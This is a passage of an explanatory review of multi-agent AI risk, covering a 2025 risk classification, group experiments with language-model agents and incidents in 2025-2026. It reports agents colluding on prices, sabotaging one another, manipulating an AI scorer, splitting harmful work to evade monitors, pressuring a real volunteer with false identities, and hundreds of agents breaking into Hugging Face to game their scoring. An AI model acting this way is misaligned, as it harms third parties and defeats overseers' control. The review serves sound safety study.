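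In his talk, Hammond already described the three types of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and most of their causes. He listed eight causes, including problems with training data. The published report has seven, and it discusses under another heading the habits that models pick up from human data. Hammond also said the foundation was about to propose multi-agent tests to the safety institute that the British government was then setting up. He promised his audience a draft before Christmas, but the report came out 14 months after the talk.

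Meanwhile, the same point had appeared in a more general work on language models, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which Anwar and colleagues published in April 2024. They called single-agent alignment and safety "insufficient for assuring desirable outcomes in multi-agent settings", in a sentence quoted in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Hammond, Alan Chan and Jakob Foerster helped write both *Foundational Challenges* and the foundation's report, so the two are not independent signs of growing concern.

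### The classification of February 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors from about 30 institutions. They include people from nearly every line of work described so far: Clifton, Foerster, Leibo and Oesterheld from research on conflict and cooperation, Kulveit from the work on gradual disempowerment, and Parkes and Wellman from the 2015 grants. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

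Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and, if so, how the agents' goals compare.

| Do people want cooperation? | The agents' goals | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly in conflict | Conflict |
| Yes | Completely opposed | None |
| No | Not divided further | Collusion |

The third row is empty because agents with completely opposed goals can gain only at each other's expense, so they have no joint benefit to miss out on. Goals count as "identical" only if the agents win or lose together, as members of a team do, which excludes two agents that both want a prize only one can win.

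Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves, because agents will get better at communicating and at predicting one another, and agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents will be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people need.

They exclude any risk that a single AI system could create in essentially the same way, which rules out alignment itself. Without this rule, the category would include almost every danger of AI, since most systems will eventually interact with others. They also chose smaller-scale examples than the catastrophes Critch and Krueger had described, and used real events and experiments where they could.

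The exclusion is hard to apply even to one of their own experiments. They took 100 news articles from BuzzFeed and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write ten factual questions about each. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent initially to less than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

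Hammond and colleagues present this as an example of errors spreading through a network of AI systems. But the same model wrote every version, and one program that kept rewriting its own text would presumably lose facts in the same way. A real network would make the problem harder to notice, because each website's owner might see only the version the site copied.

### Two drivers and an emergency vehicle

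Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers who must clear a path for an emergency vehicle to show that agents with the same goal can still fail together. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. In each run, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described the scene to both drivers, and each chose an action.

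The specially trained drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 (5 percent) for models without the special training. Forty runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The design almost guaranteed that drivers with opposite rules would get in each other's way. It is more informative that the untrained models nearly always cleared a path. Training made each driver better suited to its own country but made the pair much worse at clearing a path, and testing either driver among others with the same training would not have revealed the problem.

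The experiment cannot show how often real cars would fail. Cars in one country normally follow the same rules, and cars that can communicate might agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues expect the danger to persist where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources. Shoham and Tennenholtz's solution from the 1990s, one traffic law for every robot, would also work here if someone has the authority to impose it on both manufacturers.

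### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues call the causes of these failures risk factors. Most of them can contribute to more than one type of failure, and a single failure can involve several of them. For example, hidden information can start a conflict, rapid reactions can escalate it, and a lack of trust can prevent a truce.

| Risk factor | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark | Earlier experiment |
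| Network effects: small changes spread through connected agents | One doctored image passed harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents | Earlier experiment |
| Selection pressures: training and competition favour harmful traits | Over several generations, groups of GPT-4 agents became less cooperative, while groups of Claude agents did not | Earlier experiment |
| Destabilizing dynamics: agents that react to one another set off feedback loops | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010 | Historical event |
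| Commitment and trust: agents cannot make credible promises, or make dangerous ones | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated | Historical event |
| Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals combine to design a dangerous compound | Hypothetical case |
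| Multi-agent security: interaction creates new ways to attack | Two models together wrote vulnerable code that each usually failed to produce alone | Earlier experiment |

The trading result confirms Wellman's 2015 fear that an agent might learn manipulation without anyone teaching it. In a more encouraging related experiment, Wang and Wellman found that a spoofing program could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but its false signals then had less effect on the market. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a spammer who misspells words to evade a filter, which makes the message less persuasive.

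The number of steps the doctored image needed to spread through the simulated network grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If each affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles every round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds. A network ten times as large would need only three or four more rounds. A larger network therefore gives people very little extra time to notice an attack and approve a response.

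In the test of selection pressures, agents played a repeated game in which cooperating hurt the individual but helped the group, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products, but the test still shows that models with similar abilities can form groups that behave very differently.

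The crash of 2010 is weaker evidence of multi-agent risk than safety researchers had often assumed. Critch and Krueger had attributed it to trading programs owned by competing firms. Hammond and colleagues cite more recent studies, which found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances. The crash therefore shows that interacting programs can amplify a shock, but not that they can create one.

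German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017, are a better historical example. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent where two stations competed and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one station, and motorists paid the higher prices. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

The examples of commitment fit the category less well, because neither involved two AI systems. The Dead Hand was an automatic threat by one state against another. Hammond and colleagues pair it with an accident in 2003, when an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Both cases show the danger of leaving a decision to a machine.

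Emergent agency has the least support, as it is the only factor for which Hammond and colleagues have no case study, and they call their discussion of it speculative. They compare a group with emergent agency to a termite colony, which builds a mound that no single termite could build. They also imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each is designed only to keep users engaged or remove unwanted posts.

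The clearest numbers come from security. The code experiment split the task between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards bypassed. The capable model handled the parts that were difficult but looked harmless, and the weaker one handled the parts that were easy but plainly harmful. Individual models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, while the combination succeeded 43 percent of the time. A malicious person still had to divide up the work, so this is misuse as well as multi-agent risk. But a developer who tested each model separately would have underestimated what that person could do.

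Hammond and colleagues added their own experiment on whether a model would try to deceive an AI overseer. They trained a small language model on 120 invented documents, such as news reports and scientific papers, that mentioned how hidden instructions can manipulate other models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases and sometimes obtained a score of 1,000. It never tried this when it expected a human scorer. Nobody asked the model to manipulate the scorer during the test, but the researchers had taught it about the method beforehand. The result therefore shows what a model may do with such knowledge, but not that models will invent the attack themselves.

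The classification rests on 13 case studies. Seven come from earlier research, three are historical, and three are new experiments by Hammond and colleagues. None of the historical cases involved language-model agents, and the foundation acknowledged in its launch announcement, *New report*, that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. Serious incidents involving such agents occurred later in 2025 and in 2026.

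### Why researchers had neglected these risks

Hammond and colleagues think the field had systematically underestimated and understudied multi-agent risks, and they give three reasons. Few systems of interacting advanced agents existed, and most of those operated in controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Making even one advanced AI system safe was still an unsolved problem, and adding more agents could only make it harder. Work on many of the risks also requires cooperation among several disciplines.

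The shortage of systems is a good explanation for the delay in studying language-model agents, but a poor one for trading and pricing programs, which provide two of the three historical cases. Researchers began with single agents because that problem was hard enough. This justifies postponing work on many agents only if solutions for one agent also work for many, and Hammond had told safety researchers in 2023 that multi-agent risks were different in kind.

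The neglect of multi-agent risk also weakened research on aligning a single powerful model. Two methods for doing so, debate between AI systems and the use of one model to oversee another, depend on the systems not colluding against the people they serve. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such methods withstand collusion.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind questioned in *Distributional AGI Safety* whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system. They observed that most safety methods assume that one institution will build AGI and can test, align and restrict it before release. They thought AGI might instead appear first as a "patchwork AGI", in a network of agents that are not generally intelligent individually.

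They give the example of producing a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough specialists, and standard ways for agents to find and hire one another, such a network might be able to do nearly everything people can. It could form without anyone planning it, and no developer would have tested the network as a whole.

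Drexler had proposed something similar in 2019, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, but they add an analysis of the consequences for safety. They also answer Yudkowsky's objection that a group thinks slowly because its members must put their ideas into words. AI agents can exchange information very quickly, many may be copies of one model, and a coordinating agent can deal with every member without layers of managers.

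A patchwork is plausible for two reasons, though the first is weakening. Tomašev and colleagues noted that individual agents had uneven skills and that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete at roughly four months. At that rate, the limit would rise from three hours to 24 within a year, and a single agent would depend less on others. Second, even if a top model can do everything, a business may prefer a cheaper specialist for routine work, so a network could still form because of price.

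A patchwork might not arrive on a clear date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that work together closely. They propose four layers of protection: well-designed markets, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade with one another in an environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. People would check the results before they affected anything outside.

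The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four stops 90 percent of dangerous events. If their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same events, as many as one in ten could.

A larger difficulty is who would build the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that forms spontaneously, but a closed market needs an operator who can keep agents inside it. Firms whose agents earn more on the open internet would have a reason to stay out, and social laws had a similar weakness.

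### Governments and insurers

Official bodies took up the subject as companies began to use agents widely. In 2025, scientists and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, which they grouped into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met there and added a fourth area, society's resilience, which includes monitoring groups of agents already in use.

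The 2026 meeting also produced ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, one of which is the stability of multi-agent systems. This principle covers failures caused by interactions between agents rather than by a faulty or hacked agent. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and organizations that use agents should test them together even if each has passed tests on its own. The participants regarded multi-agent security as one of the areas with the most open problems.

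National authorities have also begun to address multi-agent risk. Singapore's guidance on agents warns that coordination among them can have unpredictable results. A Chinese standards committee's research report lists errors that spread between agents, deadlocks between conflicting agents, and overloaded resources. The US standards agency has asked for information about multi-agent threats as a separate subject. Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government gives practical advice on testing whole systems. None of these documents legally requires anyone to run such tests.

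Tests between companies are especially hard to arrange. Hammond and colleagues point out that rival developers may need to test their agents together, since the agents will interact in use, but may be reluctant to reveal commercially sensitive information. They suggest that governments could help, for example through their AI safety institutes. Responsibility is also unclear, because existing law may hold nobody liable if two agents cause a loss that no developer or user intended or could reasonably have expected.

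Insurers have a financial interest in the problem because their business depends on most customers not suffering losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion.

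According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Insurers protect themselves by excluding some shared failures and by limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pay for research on failures across many agents, and for mechanisms that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally. Trout and colleagues concede that unexpected behaviour among interacting agents had so far neither lasted long nor caused catastrophic losses.

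### Six papers and fifty people

One review offers limited evidence that the research effort remains small. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, up to July 2025, and found 163 that engaged seriously with the other field's concerns. A language model sorted the content of these 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest theme, that safe individual systems do not guarantee a safe collective, appeared in six papers, or just under 4 percent.

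The figure of six depends on two uncertain steps. In the first, a language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field, and the researchers scored 272 papers themselves to check it. Their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 on one measure and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not based on independent judgements. In the second step, which produced the six, nobody compared the model's sorting with an independent human judgement.

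The count leaves out papers on collusion or coordination written only for safety researchers. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the 2025 classification, so the recommendation to study the subject more comes from someone already working on it.

Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study emergent multi-agent failures full time, but they give no method or source. The lead author works for a company that specializes in insuring AI, which has a commercial interest in drawing attention to neglected risks.

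Still, the estimate is plausible if "full time" and "emergent" are taken strictly. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 11 staff, and many of the 44 people who wrote its classification had other research to do. A count that included part-time work, or all research on cooperation among agents, would be much higher. The number could change quickly. The $10 million fund announced in June 2026 would pay for 33 projects at $300,000 each. If each project employed one new full-time researcher on these failures, a workforce of fifty would grow by two-thirds.

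## Groups of language-model agents: experiments and incidents

Researchers were testing groups of language-model agents by 2024 and had a large body of results by the end of 2026. Between November 2025 and August 2026, three incidents were also disclosed in which agents targeted real people or organizations.

### A reserve that grows back

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024 to test whether groups of language-model agents could preserve a renewable resource. Most groups failed. Companies have since replaced those models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied a similar question with later models and examined when depletion starts.

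In one simulation, four copies of the same model act as electricity users who have surplus power by day and need power at night. Each can store energy privately, add to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve or reduce its demand. Each is told to keep its own supply going. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others take.

The reserve grows back fastest at a middling level. In a simplified version, a reserve that holds S units out of a capacity K regrows by

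rS(1 − S/K)

per round, which is largest when the reserve is half full. If K = 100 and r = 0.4, a half-full reserve regrows by 10 units a round. Agents that together take 12 units reduce it to 48, and the shortfall then widens, because a reserve of 30 regrows by only 8.4. The longer the agents overuse it, the more they have to cut back to save it.

Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved the reserve as long as their total demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, and the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest within five to seven rounds. The agents had less power for themselves in later rounds.

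Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, so selfishness alone does not explain why the agents failed to preserve it. The agents behaved like users who cared much less about the future. In the one-round game between the two firms, by contrast, selfish agents have no later rounds to protect. However, two of the three models were small, inexpensive versions, and the agents could not see or talk to one another, so they had little reason to expect restraint from the others.

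### Many copies of one model

Several of the failures in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments on its own Claude models happened because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another test, agents could build anything they thought impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

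This sameness can make a habit that is harmless in one agent overload a shared system. Suppose 100 agents share a server, and each has a 10 percent chance of sending a request each second. If they act independently, the server receives about 10 requests a second. If they all send or hold back together, it receives either 100 or none. In the job-queue experiment, the agents all resorted to rapid automatic requests, and in one run they made about 20,500 requests for each job the system accepted.

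Agents that reason similarly also find it easier to collude. In the pricing game, where agents colluded with or without a private channel, every agent had the same costs and goal. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and developers, so these tests probably overstate the effect. The tests are most relevant where one company's model performs most of the work.

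Coordination also had benefits. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. The group did better mainly because it could choose where to look. About half of its finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents had no instructions to search, and in the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

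### Decisions with scattered information

A group can also fail because no member has all the facts. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B. Each agent also knows one more strength of B that the others don't. Each therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B, although together they know five strengths of B. They will choose B only if each agent shares what it alone knows and believes what the others tell it.

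Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this type, with 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. The weaker groups did worse than the 50 percent expected from chance because the facts that every agent knew pointed to the wrong answer, and discussion did not correct this.

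More trust would help such a group, but it would hurt an agent dealing with liars. In a separate test, an agent chose routes on the advice of four scouts, one of which gave false reports at a set rate. The agent could detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. When the liar lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models, a smaller and cheaper line, fell to about 62 percent. Agents therefore need to distinguish reliable reports from false ones, rather than simply become more or less trusting.

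### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment on conflict, Anthropic had three copies of one model work on the same program for four hours. It told each copy to convert the program into a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. The company based the experiment on something it had seen in real use.

Agents on every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four types: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all three agreed to settle; and no settlement.

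Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 episodes, or about 118, ended in a truce. That figure describes only how the episodes ended, and in some of the Mythos episodes one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

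Agents can also reach a truce without serving their principals. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent programming in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their own users' orders. A person might well approve of this, since only one version could survive, but nobody had authorized the agents to settle the matter. In other episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

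### Teams with one principal

The three agents had conflicting orders, but teams whose members all have the same goal can also behave worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026, tried to explain why. It built on the earlier finding that teams were better than single agents at serving business goals but worse at following the developer's rules.

In its main test, a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Both goals cannot be met. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent means treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost is

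(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single Mythos Preview agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

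The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote separate parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference was only 4 points between runs matched on which of these steps they completed. The explanation fits the news task less well. The same behaviour appeared there, but it consistently accounted for the gap in only one model.

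Having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem, nor did telling the reviewers to concentrate on safety or giving the team a group chat. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety document. The lead seems to make it more likely that someone checks the whole program, while the document seems to make each agent more cautious about its own part.

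The study shows that dividing up the work changed which goal the teams favoured, although nobody had asked for that change. It does not show that the teams ignored their instructions, because their cheaper programs came closer to one of the two goals they were given. The study covered only Claude models.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together*, published in October 2026, compared one coordinator that acts for all users with a team in which each user has a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The scores below are percentages of the best achievable value, except in the clinic setting, where they are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

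| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for code changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

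The agents in these teams could send messages. Without messages, teams that shared a computing budget almost completely failed (7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5). But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better over the same episodes when agents could not message one another directly (81 percent) than when they could (70 percent). Without direct messages, they could still get information from shared patient notes.

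The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. Agents running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total value can favour behaviour that the affected users would resent.

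At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. Opus 5 teams sometimes missed an urgent patient's deadline when the facts about that patient were spread over several calls. In 80 percent of these cases, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

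Simple procedures fixed much of this. Firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 group-order episodes, 73 percent succeeded with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5 percent without it. These failures were mostly miscoordination rather than deep conflicts of interest, since the users' competing requests left room for compromise. Agents would need another remedy where no compromise satisfies everyone, as in the fight over programming languages.

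### Espionage and the British tests

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group divided the work among several copies of Claude so that each part looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognize the campaign. This was a case of misuse, since people planned and directed it, but it is relevant to multi-agent safety because the safeguards examined agents separately and the harm was visible only when their work was viewed together. The 2025 classification had warned of this danger after an experiment in which two models together did what each usually failed to do alone.

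The second incident began during testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. No malicious person started it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

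In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

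One agent did most of this. However, it left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. This also complicates how researchers count failures, because a tester normally treats 122 runs as 122 separate trials. If one run can help the next misbehave, ten bad runs may have a single origin, and a model's failure rate depends on which runs came before.

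### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, and a large group of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

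METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents acted as they did. Two researchers from METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

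The incident began with exercises that the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (about 22 percent), but those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents assigned these exercises looked for ways to cheat, found the board and began to pool their work. They soon had the answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked.

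METR used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 participating agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined. A participant could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
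| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that its summaries might present the agents too favorably or exaggerate their coordination.

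The agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of a group of computers that OpenAI used for research. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data. The attack did not help the agents, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they expected, and they could have submitted the answers they already had.

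Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data because it considered the plan manipulative. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### Group failure or individual misbehaviour

These facts support two readings of the Hugging Face incident. The first is that each agent was already misbehaving and the usual safeguards were missing. Anderson acknowledges that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that attempts to get around limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts.

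OpenAI also had a monitor that checked agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that the company disabled monitoring on purpose, whereas OpenAI says it had not extended its safeguards to all internal tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. If OpenAI is right, measures designed for single agents could have prevented most of the damage.

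On the second reading, the group turned minor cheating into a serious attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. Most had been working on something else until one agent announced a breakthrough. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, but went ahead when a third agent posted "GO".

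Sharing also makes rare discoveries much more dangerous. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can find a way into a company's systems. Among 1,200 isolated agents, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and probably only one or two do. If they share what they find, a single success lets all 1,200 in.

Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task so that others could learn something. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have no reason to do this. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had almost used up their computing allowance or believed they had already ruined their chances. But one with a very large allowance left also agreed after others urged it to. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when agents applied habits from training in which they were supposed to work together.

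Each reading explains a different part of the incident. Agents reached the board because of individual misbehaviour and impossible tasks, and nobody stopped them in time because monitoring was missing. Interaction among the agents best explains how a few discoveries became an attack by 700 of them. The incident is therefore a case of multi-agent risk as defined here, but other kinds of safeguards could also have prevented it.

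The group's effect on each agent's conduct is harder to determine. The best evidence would be a comparison with agents that had the same tasks and time but no board. METR's records covered only agents that had used the board, not the tens of thousands of others, and its researchers could not run the comparison themselves because OpenAI had closed off access to the main model. The motives in the table suggest that most agents were still concerned with their own test, since nearly all wanted to learn about the scoring and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

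The first reading applies less well to the espionage campaign. At OpenAI, a monitor could have caught individual agents because they wrote openly about breaking rules. In the espionage campaign, the copies of Claude received innocent-looking tasks, so a monitor that examined each agent separately had much less to find.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or training run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test systems and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible.

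Most of these measures would make sense for a single dangerous agent, but one is specifically about groups. OpenAI listed "multi-agent alignment" among its priorities and is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. AISI's three lessons were to restrict internet access, monitor tests while they run, and make sure that agents can solve the tasks as intended. Restricting access may also cut off channels between agents, but none of the lessons was about testing how agents behave together.

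In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also used the words "warning shot". Multi-agent safety research was already growing before the attack. Google DeepMind and its partners had announced their $10 million fund a month earlier, in June. Anthropic published its experiments in August and called for test environments and online systems designed for interacting agents.

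Pre-release tests had changed much less. Anderson reviewed developers' system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results, as of 26 August 2026. The card for Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. None of these tests would have shown whether thousands of agents working on separate tasks would find one another and cooperate against the rules.

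Companies also continued to train agents to work in teams. OpenAI sells products that depend on communication between agents and does not regard such communication as a problem in itself. Training agents to be warier of one another also has risks. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8. OpenAI will have to design its new exercises so that agents learn to refuse strangers' orders without becoming hostile to all strangers.

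## What the delay cost

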